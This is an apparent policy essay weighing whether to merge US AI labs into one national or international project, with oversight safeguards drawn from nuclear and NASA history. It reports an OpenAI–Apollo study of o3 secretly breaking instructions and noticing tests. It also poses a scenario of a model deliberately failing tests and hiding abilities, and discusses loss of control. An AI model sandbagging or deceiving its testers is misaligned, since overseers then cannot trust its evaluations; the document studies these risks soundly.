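Competing labs also do safety work that they could keep to themselves or skip. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent safety lab. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model various tests designed to tempt it into secretly breaking its instructions, and it did so in 13 per cent of cases. After they trained it to read and reason about rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent. They also reported that the model often realised it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

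OpenAI thus told its customers and competitors that one of its products sometimes deceived people, and gave other labs a way to reduce the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published the faults they found in each other's models that summer. These disclosures are hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom, in which a lab would spend nothing on safety unless it helped it win. The companies may have wanted to look responsible or attract researchers, but competition gives them reasons to want both.

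Published research is a poor measure of how safely a lab works. A company can publish a good study of deception and then release a model before its own testers have finished. DeepMind has also reportedly held back findings that made Google's models look bad.

Researchers could learn more about the effect of competition without waiting for a merger. They could check whether labs shorten their safety tests after a competitor announces a new model, and whether labs that have fallen behind shorten them more than the leaders do. They would need to know when each test began and ended, what it found, and who approved the release. A regulator could require labs to keep those records and let independent researchers compare them.

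## The arguments for and against a single project

Even if competition makes the labs less careful, merging them could be a mistake. Besides changing how hard they race, a merger would give one organisation the country's most capable AI, and China would have to decide how to respond.

### The case for merging

A government that oversees five labs has to understand five sets of training methods, keep inspectors at five companies and notice if any of them hides something. Few people know frontier models well enough to inspect them, so five teams would probably each be weaker than one large team at a single project. But the large team could not check one lab's answers against another's.

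Having fewer developers might also reduce the chance of disaster, even if no lab were rushing. If each of five labs independently had a 5 per cent chance of building an AI that escaped human control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With a single project, it might stay at 5 per cent. But the labs train similar models by similar methods, so their risks are not independent. If they all shared the same flaw, merging them would make no difference. The risk also depends more on the number of risky models than on the number of labs, so a merged project that trained as many new models as the five labs would have might be no safer.

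A merger would end the race between American labs, which is the main argument for it in the simplest race model. It could also lengthen the American lead over China by pooling the country's chips, and the project's leaders could use part of that lead to proceed more cautiously. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought think a pause would be most valuable after AI reaches human level but before it far surpasses people, because that is when AI would first threaten humanity's survival and when safety work would be especially useful. A project a year ahead of its nearest rival could pause for six months and still be in front, but a lab two months ahead could not.

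With a single project, stopping would also take only one decision. After USS Thresher sank, the Navy could restrict every submarine at once, whereas a lab that halts today has no power over the others. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a US national project, accept that having fewer developers might make a domestic halt simpler. They add that a project that decided its own plan was too dangerous could switch to building the technology for enforcing a halt. But the project could also decide to continue, and there would be no cautious competitor to set a better example.

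Barnett and Scher also compared a national project with three other possible futures, rating each on four risks.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
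| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and a three-step scale could hide a difference between two risks that are both rated high. Still, a national project rates better than lightly regulated labs only on misuse, because it would keep dangerous models from spreading. It rates worse on war and lock-in.

### How a merger would concentrate power

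Hadshar and Davidson use "centralising" to mean merging all the Western projects or shutting down all but the leading one. They describe several ways this would concentrate power, starting with the loss of competitors. The single project would have more money, chips and researchers than any lab has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill to detect wrongdoing and a reason to report it.

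Opponents of a single project particularly fear secret loyalties, where a developer trains a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone's. The public could not detect this through normal use, and even experts might need a lot of time and access. Rival labs employ many of the people best able to find such a flaw, and the labs would profit from exposing it.

A single project would also give the public less access to advanced AI. Competing labs have to sell good models quickly and cheaply or lose their customers, but a single project could keep its best model for itself. If several labs sell models of about the same quality, a newspaper investigating the government can use AI nearly as good as the government's own. The newspaper could not do this if the only lab answered to that government and sold the public an older model.

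Finally, the project would have closer ties with the executive. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to work with AGI developers however many there are, but a President has limited time and can direct one project much more closely than five. The project would also gain access to the government's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

Together these changes would make a coup easier. Someone trying to seize power illegally usually needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle, especially if nobody outside the government had AI of similar quality. Hadshar and Davidson also worry that fewer people would gradually have any real say over the future and that society would try out fewer ways of living.

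A merged project could have rules against this, such as a requirement to let many companies sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less reliable than competition. A lab with rivals sells access because its business depends on it, whereas a single project would do so only while someone enforced the rule. They had seen no plan that convincingly explained what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough.

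A merger would add less to the danger if power would become concentrated anyway, as it might if one lab pulled far enough ahead. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. Keeping the labs separate would not protect against that unless the government also stopped the leading lab from using its advantage this way.

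### How China might respond

Suppose that without a merger, American labs would build AGI in 18 months and Chinese labs in 27. If merging the American labs cut their time to 14 months, the American lead would grow from 9 months to 13. But if China responded by merging its own labs and reached AGI in 22 months, the lead would be only 8 months, shorter than with no merger, and both countries would have less time to prepare.

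The merger might not speed up the Americans. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic than a private lab, and with fewer independent teams it might miss good ideas. China could also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if Chinese spies stole the model weights, the Americans could quickly lose their lead.

Even with a longer lead, a government might not be much more cautious. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that merged its labs to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment. Its leaders would have to tell the public that they were deliberately giving up part of the advantage they had created the project to gain.

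The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason for pessimism. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the works that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. A national AI project whose declared purpose was to stay ahead of China would look much worse to the Chinese government than the Baruch Plan did to the Soviets, since it would not even include an offer to share control.

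Other countries might respond with more than research. Barnett and Scher imagine the United States and China sabotaging each other's projects, or Russia threatening nuclear war to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves. These are extreme cases, but a government that expected its rival to gain permanent military superiority within months might consider steps it would normally rule out.

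Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would probably intensify the race with China overall. They would change their minds if China turned out to lack the chips to keep up, or if the United States merged its labs with surprising efficiency. In either case the American lead would grow, which would make it easier for the project to wait.

### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict and the replies

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power extremely without reducing the other dangers much. They think regulators could limit racing between American labs, and the government could help or require several labs to guard their weights. They also think that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects.

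They deny that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of labs that can compete, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI cost each firm $100 billion and the market for it was worth $250 billion, two firms could split the revenue and each make a $25 billion profit. If a third firm joined them, all three would lose money. The government will certainly want a large role, but it can get one through contracts and partnerships, without merging the labs.

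The most serious objection to Hadshar and Davidson's verdict is that people might lose control of the AI. A project's ability to make someone a dictator matters only if people still control the AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many of their critics do, and say they have not modelled how that risk trades off against the risk of dictatorship.

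A rough calculation shows how much depends on that estimate. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of losing control by a quarter but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The two effects balance if the chance of losing control without the merger is 20 per cent. At 8 per cent, the merger would remove only 2 points of risk and do more harm than good, while at 60 per cent it would remove 15 points and be well worth it.

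Expecting AI to end in disaster is not enough to justify a merger, though. Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, but they rate that risk as high with or without a national project. In their view, a merger would reduce the risk by much less than a quarter, because even a single careful project would lack a way to control what it was building.

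People also disagree about whether one lab's failure would be enough to cause disaster or one lab's success would be enough to protect everyone. Suppose five labs each have an independent 40 per cent chance of finding a reliable way to control very powerful AI, and a merged project would have the same 40 per cent chance. If one success is enough, because the successful lab can share its method or use its AI to protect everyone else, five labs have a 92 per cent chance of a good result (1 − 0.6⁵). If one failure is enough for disaster, all five have to succeed, and the chance is about 1 per cent.

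Both calculations assume that the labs' results are independent, so they exaggerate the difference. Which calculation is closer to the truth depends on how well people and well-behaved AI could defend themselves against a dangerous system. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. A good lab can probably help more early on, when its rivals can still copy its methods and no AI can do irreversible harm.

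Critics have also argued that regulation strict enough to stop a race amounts to centralisation, because if one agency decides who may train which model, when and by what method, the labs are in effect already part of a single programme.

Congress is now considering bills that would give a regulator much of the stopping power that makes a merger attractive. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need a licence before releasing an advanced model. But this requirement would not by itself prevent a lab from training a model or using it internally, and some of the greatest dangers could arise at those stages.

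Hadshar and Davidson would still count licensed labs as separate projects. The distinction matters because a regulator can refuse permission but does not hold the weights and cannot order the labs' staff to build something. An official who wanted to misuse the technology would have to persuade or force a company to help, and other companies would have comparable models. Strict licensing therefore provides part of the benefit of central control while avoiding some of the danger. It works only if the regulator is competent and independent, but the same would be true of whoever oversaw a merged project.

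A merger would also depend heavily on the government in office, which would choose the project's leaders. If it chose someone careless, researchers who disagreed would have no other American lab to join. A fair comparison between a merger and today's separate labs would assume the same quality of government in both cases, since officials who could not regulate five labs properly would be unlikely to run one well. Supporters of a merger tend to assume that the project would be well run, while opponents tend to assume that it would be badly run.

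### An international project

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, tentatively prefers a project that several democracies run together. In a Forethought paper on the idea, he compares it with a US-only project, regulated private companies and a global project under the United Nations.

Compared with a US-only project, a coalition would make it harder for any one government to use AI to set up a dictatorship, and other countries would have more reason to see it as legitimate. It might also have a larger lead, because its members would pool their resources. But more officials would have to agree on decisions, which could cause delay or serious mistakes, and more people would have access to secrets. Compared with regulated companies, a coalition would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misaligned AI, but it would also concentrate power and reduce innovation. A United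 Nations project would be more legitimate still, but MacAskill thinks that governments are less likely to agree to one and that the Security Council could paralyse it.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why MacAskill cares so much about who governs the project. The first developer of AGI would have to decide whose instructions its AI ultimately follows. If that AI improved itself quickly enough, the developer could gain the advantage it needed to dominate every other country, which would in effect make it a world government. MacAskill thinks this is likely enough to plan for, but does not claim that it will happen.

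A private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government could take control of it first. He also thinks a company would be the worst choice to hold such power, since corporate boards are not meant to govern countries and a chief executive might ignore them. He would prefer a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, so that its members could later design something better with AI's help.

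His argument for leaving out most of the world's governments is less persuasive. Moving from rule by one person to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding the coalition from hundreds of millions to everyone on Earth multiplies that number only about tenfold. He therefore expects the first change to add far more to the variety of moral views represented. But that assumes every tenfold increase is worth about the same, which the billions of people added in the last step might reasonably dispute. His argument that the United States would never accept a global democracy is probably stronger.

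MacAskill's conclusion differs from Hadshar and Davidson's partly because they asked a different question. They compared one Western project with several and assumed that the single project would be mostly American, while he relies on allied governments to restrain Washington. Those governments would need bargaining power, which some of them, notably the Netherlands and Japan, have because they supply equipment that chip makers cannot easily replace. That power might fade once the project had all the chips it needed. MacAskill himself lists concentrated power among his main doubts about the plan.

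### The debate on nationalisation

Some people want public control mainly because they do not trust the companies' owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to a few very rich men. He notes that some of the labs' researchers think AI could kill everyone within a decade, and that the public cannot see inside the labs to judge whether to believe them. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he clarifies that he wants the government to seize the companies, not rescue their investors.

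Seizing AI companies would be difficult under American law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the government would have to pay fair compensation under the Fifth Amendment for any property it took. Anthropic alone was worth $1.3 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That is about 16 times Levin and Maas's estimate of what a new Manhattan Project would cost in its most expensive year.

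Ackerman also objects that AI companies are becoming part of the national security state. Nationalising them could complete that process, unless Congress put them under a civilian body that the military and intelligence agencies did not control. Unlike the present owners, a public owner would answer to voters, but voters could hold it to account only if they knew what it was doing.

Others want the public to share in the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders wants his proposed 50 per cent public stake in AI companies to pay for a fund that would distribute the gains. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* that Altman asked to meet Sanders and said he supported the general idea but not a stake that large. A small stake in each lab would leave the labs competing, but with half the votes in every lab, the government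 might be able to make them work together. The country could then end up with something like a joint project without having debated whether it wanted one.

Adam Thierer opposes all these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls full government ownership "hard" nationalisation and shareholdings or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He argues that both rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He sees markets as a way to find out which ideas work, since nobody knows in advance. If the government owns AI companies, he expects officials to start choosing which firms and technical methods deserve support. He also sees a threat to free speech. He would rather address people's concerns with broad taxes and general regulations.

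SEMATECH's costly early factory supports Thierer's point about discovery. The consortium recovered because its members could change direction and had kept their own research going. A merged AI project would have no separate research to fall back on. But Thierer's argument is weaker where a failed experiment harms people who had no part in it. A company can release a phone and learn from poor sales that it is bad, but releasing an AI is not a safe way to learn that it helps people make biological weapons.

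*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a compromise in which private companies develop AGI within a framework set by government, and investors around the world can buy shares in those companies. The model's main advantage is that it builds on existing companies, which matters if AGI is close. But buying shares takes money, so people in poor countries would get little of the profit and even less control.

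### How far the historical cases carry over

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) distrusts the habit of looking for precedents. In *Against historic normalization*, he argues that people facing an uncertain future tend to choose historical comparisons with a reassuring ending, such as the nuclear arms race, which the world survived. His warning also applies to the accidents at NASA and in the Navy. Investigators could find the cause of each accident and write new rules, but people might not get that chance if they lost control of a powerful AI.

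Rebecca Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect. An American President can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, which makes most Americans uncomfortable, according to polls she cites. Gibbons sees a similar danger in letting the head of a single company decide to release a powerful model, although the harm would come later, through other people's misuse of it. With five competing labs, the least cautious of the five chief executives can make that decision alone. A merger would leave one chief executive, and would be a clear improvement only if someone else also had to agree to the release.

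Hatz defends comparisons with nuclear history even where the technologies differ, because they give researchers precise language for rivalry and deterrence, show which policies are unlikely to work, and remind people that governments once seriously discussed ideas as radical as international control of atomic energy. Using these comparisons still requires checking whether the reason each lesson held in the past applies to AI.

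The most obvious difference is that private firms already lead in AI. Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), also by Tooze, traces the technology to the commercial world of search engines and online advertising. In 1942 no company had a bomb programme for Groves to take over. The Manhattan Project is therefore weaker evidence that officials could take command of AI development, because they would depend on people who had built the technology for private firms and could resign. The lessons about capture are stronger, since a government that relies on the labs' knowledge will find it hard to overrule them. A joint project would probably also have more trouble than SEMATECH did in getting members to send their best engineers.

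Model weights can also be copied, and stealing them would save a thief far more work than spying on Los Alamos saved the Soviet Union. The failure of secrecy there therefore matters more for AI, while experience with controlling nuclear materials matters less, although Hatz describes proposals to control advanced chips in a similar way. Chip controls would make a stolen model harder to run on a large scale, but would do little once many people with ordinary access to chips had a copy.

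AI also earns money immediately, which neither the Manhattan Project nor SEMATECH did, so the lesson that a government can restrain a project by cutting its budget applies less to AI. AI's income makes Intelsat and the carmakers more relevant precedents. Intelsat's members had to agree on how to divide income as well as votes, and the carmakers' history matters because a company selling a profitable product has reason to insist that stricter safety standards are impossible to meet. But private income gives the labs some independence from the President, which they would lose in a government project.

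Progress in AI is much faster than in most of the historical cases. INPO needed more than a decade to get its best results, and Congress took even longer to split up the Atomic Energy Commission. Hashim and his colleagues reported in November 2026 that some people expected AI could train a more powerful successor by itself as soon as the following summer. This weakens any lesson that relies on an institution improving slowly through experience. It strengthens the advice to settle a consortium's powers before it receives funding, because the founders of an AI project might never get a second attempt.

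The last difference is that AI, unlike a bomb, spacecraft or satellite, can do research. Hashim and colleagues wrote that AI had already greatly accelerated Anthropic's development work, and that OpenAI had published similar but less dramatic evidence. Ord estimates that even the fastest leak of a key idea behind the bomb took about two months. If AI made research ten times faster, a project could do 20 months of work at the old pace in that time. A short lead could then become decisive, so the wartime evidence that rivals soon catch up is less reassuring than it looks.

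The project would also need fewer people. The Manhattan Project's huge workforce included Szilard, who objected, Rotblat, who left, and Segrè, who noticed the danger at Oak Ridge. If AI agents did most of the research, a director would need to persuade far fewer people to keep quiet, and far fewer could notice that something was wrong.

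## Safeguards proposed for a joint project

If few people in a joint project were able to notice a danger, the project would need to act on their warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance and proposed seven safety features for a project under the US government's direct control, without taking a position on whether such a project should exist. Three of the features directly concern oversight: rules for passing warnings upwards, rules for pausing work, and a board that can refuse permission to continue.

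### Passing warnings upwards

In her plan, technical staff report on a model at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. They also report whenever they increase its effective compute by a set factor, and whenever it shows an ability on a list the project wrote in advance. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. For a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three and DeepMind two.

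The reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a risk monitoring team, so no single manager could easily withhold one. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time such warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

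An engineer may also have a concern that no list covers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that must resolve the disagreement, whereas some agencies' channels do little more than record it. Her main model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection. In an AI project, the panel could include auditors. The engineer could remain anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and could appeal if the panel rejected it.

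Federal law already protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Such a danger is hard to prove before a model has done any harm, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests also protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

A surrogate may do little to hide an engineer's identity in a small team, because managers can guess who ran the test. They could then revoke the engineer's security clearance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Oppenheimer. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the merits of a clearance decision. The board may also be losing its independence. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, lists it among the agencies involved in a recent dispute over the President's power to dismiss their leaders.

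### Pausing a run

Any member of staff could have a training run stopped by telling a point of contact, who would stop it without asking anyone else. Senior staff might take turns in this role. While on duty, the point of contact would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member who requested the pause might have to justify it in writing to the compliance and risk monitoring teams within an hour. If those teams found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. A longer pause would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision.

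Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull. She acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse it, but an unjustified pause would do little harm if it ended within the hour. If 1,000 employees each caused one mistaken one-hour pause every five years, the project would lose 200 hours a year, or about 2 per cent of its running time.

The President could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. His order would go through the same point of contact, because the data centres would have no outside connection through which he could shut them down.

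The project would also have to stop at checkpoints until a supermajority of the board agreed to let it continue. These would come before and after a model's main training, before staff used the model internally, and before they gave it access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step was safe enough.

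Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. This is the most demanding part of her plan, because a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead of China might have to leave its data centres idle, or use them only for safer work, until researchers solved a problem that could take years.

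### A board that can refuse

The board would consist of civilian technical experts. An Act of Congress would let it approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new scale, and the use of a finished model for particular kinds of research. As far as possible, it would rule only on technical safety, leaving diplomacy and military strategy to others.

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on two nuclear agencies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The President appoints up to five experts to the board, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The department must respond to the DNFSB's recommendations but may reject them. The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, can make binding rules.

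Both models have weakened since she wrote. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the President could dismiss Federal Trade Commission members at will, because they exercise executive power. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats the ruling as covering the NRC too. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* is more cautious, but describes similar protections at dozens of agencies as being on "precarious legal footing".

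The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*, the majority relied on a tradition of independent central banking dating to the country's early history. An AI board has no such tradition. Ordering a government project to stop would almost certainly count as executive power, so the President could probably dismiss any member who refused him.

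Congress might still be able to protect a board that only gave advice, but the DNFSB's recent history suggests that this would not achieve much, because a President can weaken a board by not filling its seats. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), the DNFSB lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair retired and left two members. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that another member's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee. GAO had warned that with one member the DNFSB would lose its ability to issue recommendations or hold hearings. Lee was still the only member named on a letter that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) sent to the energy secretary in April. The agency was still monitoring nuclear sites, since the letter described what it had observed there during a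 government shutdown.

The law could be written so that vacancies slow the project instead. Suppose it required four votes from a five-seat board, however many seats were filled. If the President dismissed two members who opposed a training run, the remaining three could not approve it. Unless the law allowed temporary members, he would need the Senate to confirm at least one replacement. He could still get the run approved, but the Senate would have a chance to ask why he had dismissed the two members.

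### Audits, rivals and automated research

The internal audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the rules could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand documents and investigate whistleblowers' complaints. If the project were under the Defense Department, that department's inspector general would also report to Congress twice a year, and most of the findings would become public within 60 days. But a President can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's.

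Before each checkpoint, the risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe. It would not decide what to do about the risk, which should make it less tempted to adjust the estimate to suit a decision. Experts disagree so widely about these probabilities that the first estimates might not be very useful.

A division would track Chinese progress and plan for crises such as a threat of war or the theft of model weights. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep it separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress.

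Another team, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's laboratories, would develop ways to check whether countries were complying with an AI agreement. A forbidden computation leaves no trace comparable to enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure, so Hastings-Woodhouse favours building controls into the chips themselves. The United States and China could work on this before they trusted each other, just as American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of measuring nuclear explosions in 1988.

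Finally, safety teams would write a plan for using AI to do the project's own research, and the board would have to approve it. The plan would limit how much authority AI systems could have and how much they could speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it.

### A warning six weeks before a deadline

Suppose the President has promised that the project's new model will start AI research on 4 July. In late May, while staff are still training the model to behave as they want, an engineer finds signs that it is failing some tests on purpose. In 11 of 2,000 cases, its written reasoning mentions hiding an ability from the testers.

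The engineer's warning could stop with her team leader. If the project's list of reportable signs sets the limit for deception at 1 per cent, a rate of about half a per cent does not require a report. NASA's managers similarly put foam damage in a less serious category. But under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the engineer could still use the dissent channel or pause the run, and she chooses to pause it.

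The compliance team now has to decide whether her concern is credible. Her colleagues offer to train the model on the 11 cases until it stops mentioning the tests. This might remove the deception, or only teach the model to hide its reasoning better. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against such hasty fixes, but if the compliance team accepted one, the run could restart before the board heard the evidence.

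If the concern does reach the board, the engineer is in a much stronger position than the Challenger engineers were, because the technical team has to show that it is safe to continue. Continuing requires four of the five votes, so two doubtful members could keep the run paused. The technical team might need months to find out why the model behaved this way, so it would probably miss the deadline.

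The President could then dismiss the two members. He could also argue that falling behind China would be more dangerous than the model, and that this was a strategic question outside the board's authority. An inspector general who learned of the dispute could send an urgent report, which the department head would have to pass to Congress within seven days. Congress would then have a few weeks to act, but a law to stop the project would probably take longer to pass, and the President could veto it.

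### How other designs would handle the warning

William MacAskill's proposal for Forethought, an international project with a structure borrowed from Intelsat, would give other governments a say. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block it.

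The draft treaty omits the second condition, which matters more than it may seem. If only the founders' shares carried votes at first, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or about 78 per cent, and could approve a deployment without anyone else's support.

In the scenario, the other founders would have no reason to defend the American President's deadline, and all their leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. But they would first have to hear about the problem, and the plan includes no way for engineers at the AI companies contracted to do the work to raise objections. The project would therefore be better at stopping a model everyone knew was dangerous than at discovering the danger.

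In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy their shares. He argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would give no stake to 95.8 per cent of the world's population. Some shares might carry far more votes than others. In his illustrative figures, a founder with 1,000 special shares, each carrying 1,000 votes, could match the votes of a million ordinary shares with one vote each.

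Bostrom sees an advantage in dividing power between the company and the state. The President could not dismiss a company's board for missing his deadline, and the government could stop a company that ignored its engineer. But if the chief executive wanted the launch as much as the President did, neither would stop it. In another paper for Forethought, MacAskill also worries that the chief executive could outwit the board or collude with it.

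Under Bostrom's plan, foreign governments might hold cryptographic keys to the data centres. For example, if nine countries held keys and the data centres ran only while at least four kept sending an approval signal, any six could shut them down by withholding it. Bostrom suggests this mainly to protect foreign investors if the United States tries to seize the company, so the agreement would have to say that countries could also withhold approval for safety reasons.

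In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies, roughly like the one that developed the F-35 fighter. It would start with a pilot project and add a larger computing cluster every year or two if the previous stage went well. If the partnership kept succeeding, it could get first or exclusive access to the best chips, which would draw other developers in without a formal ban on their work.

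Belfield uses his own judgement to rank this partnership above a private or purely national project on five of seven qualities, including safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. In the scenario, tests throughout training would give the engineer's warning a good chance of becoming known, and he recommends strong protection for whistleblowers. But he expects the US government to make the final decision after consulting its partners. An ally could threaten to leave and withhold equipment for the next cluster, but that would do little to stop a model that was already nearly finished.

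Some people have also suggested splitting the work between one project and several competing companies. The project would train base models, assess their most serious risks and do the further training needed for those tasks, including building AI research agents. The companies would adapt the models and sell them. The project could not sell anything itself, so it would have less money and influence than a monopoly that did everything.

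The companies could test the model independently and might find the deception even if the project had dismissed it. But they would receive the model only after the project finished it, and by then the project might already be using it for AI research, as the President had promised. Competition could also move to the later stages of training, which can add dangerous abilities too.

### Matching safeguards to past failures

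| Past failure | Safeguard that answers it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge staff did not know that uranium in water could start a chain reaction | Reports go to several teams at once | Security rules could keep them from other teams that need them |
| Szilard's petition never reached Truman | A panel has to resolve the objection, and the employee can appeal | The panel may consist of project staff |
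| NASA asked Thiokol's engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe | The technical team has to prove that it is safe to continue | A board under pressure may accept weak proof |
| Shuttle managers put their launch date before the foam damage | A board with no deadline of its own decides | The President can replace its members |
| Slotin needed nobody's approval for his experiment | The board approves large training runs before they start | Smaller experiments may escape review |
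| Manhattan Project leaders overestimated German progress | A separate division studies rivals | It works for a government that may want a race |
| The Commerce Department abandoned its contract with Natcast | An Act of Congress establishes the board | The President can leave seats empty |

These safeguards would not stop officials from hiding embarrassing facts by calling them secret, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1947. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes publishing inspectors' findings except where they threaten national security, but the executive branch would usually decide what counts as a threat. An outside body with the power to release documents would help, but none of the five designs includes one.

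These safeguards would also do little if the overseer shared the project's ambitions. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the powers it needed but used them mainly to get more reactors built. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from independent research groups such as METR, because many of the labs' staff might have joined the project. These recruits would be less likely to have friends or investments in the labs, but a President could still choose the ones who most wanted to beat China.

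### Rules for a project that needs nobody's help

At first, a joint project would need money from Congress, foreign chips, and researchers who could resign, so others could demand that it keep its promises. If AI later did the work of its researchers, police and soldiers, there might be nobody able to enforce a court ruling against the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse's study does not cover the concentration of power, though she wants a plan in case people inside the project attempt a coup. The plan might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The army could be of little use if it relied on the same AI. Belfield relies on Congress and the courts as safeguards, and Bostrom on property law and rich and powerful shareholders, but all of these also depend on officials who obey the law.

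MacAskill's plan comes closest to an answer because other countries would hold some of the physical controls. It would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. But the project would have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controlled the data centre might copy them then. A government that seized the buildings might also bypass the shutdown switches, especially with help from a very capable AI.

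Controls inside the chips would be harder to remove. According to a RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, they are possible in principle but could take several years to develop and install. Supporters of a more flexible design estimated that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concentrated work. If the founders began this work only when the project opened, the project might reach AGI before the controls were ready.
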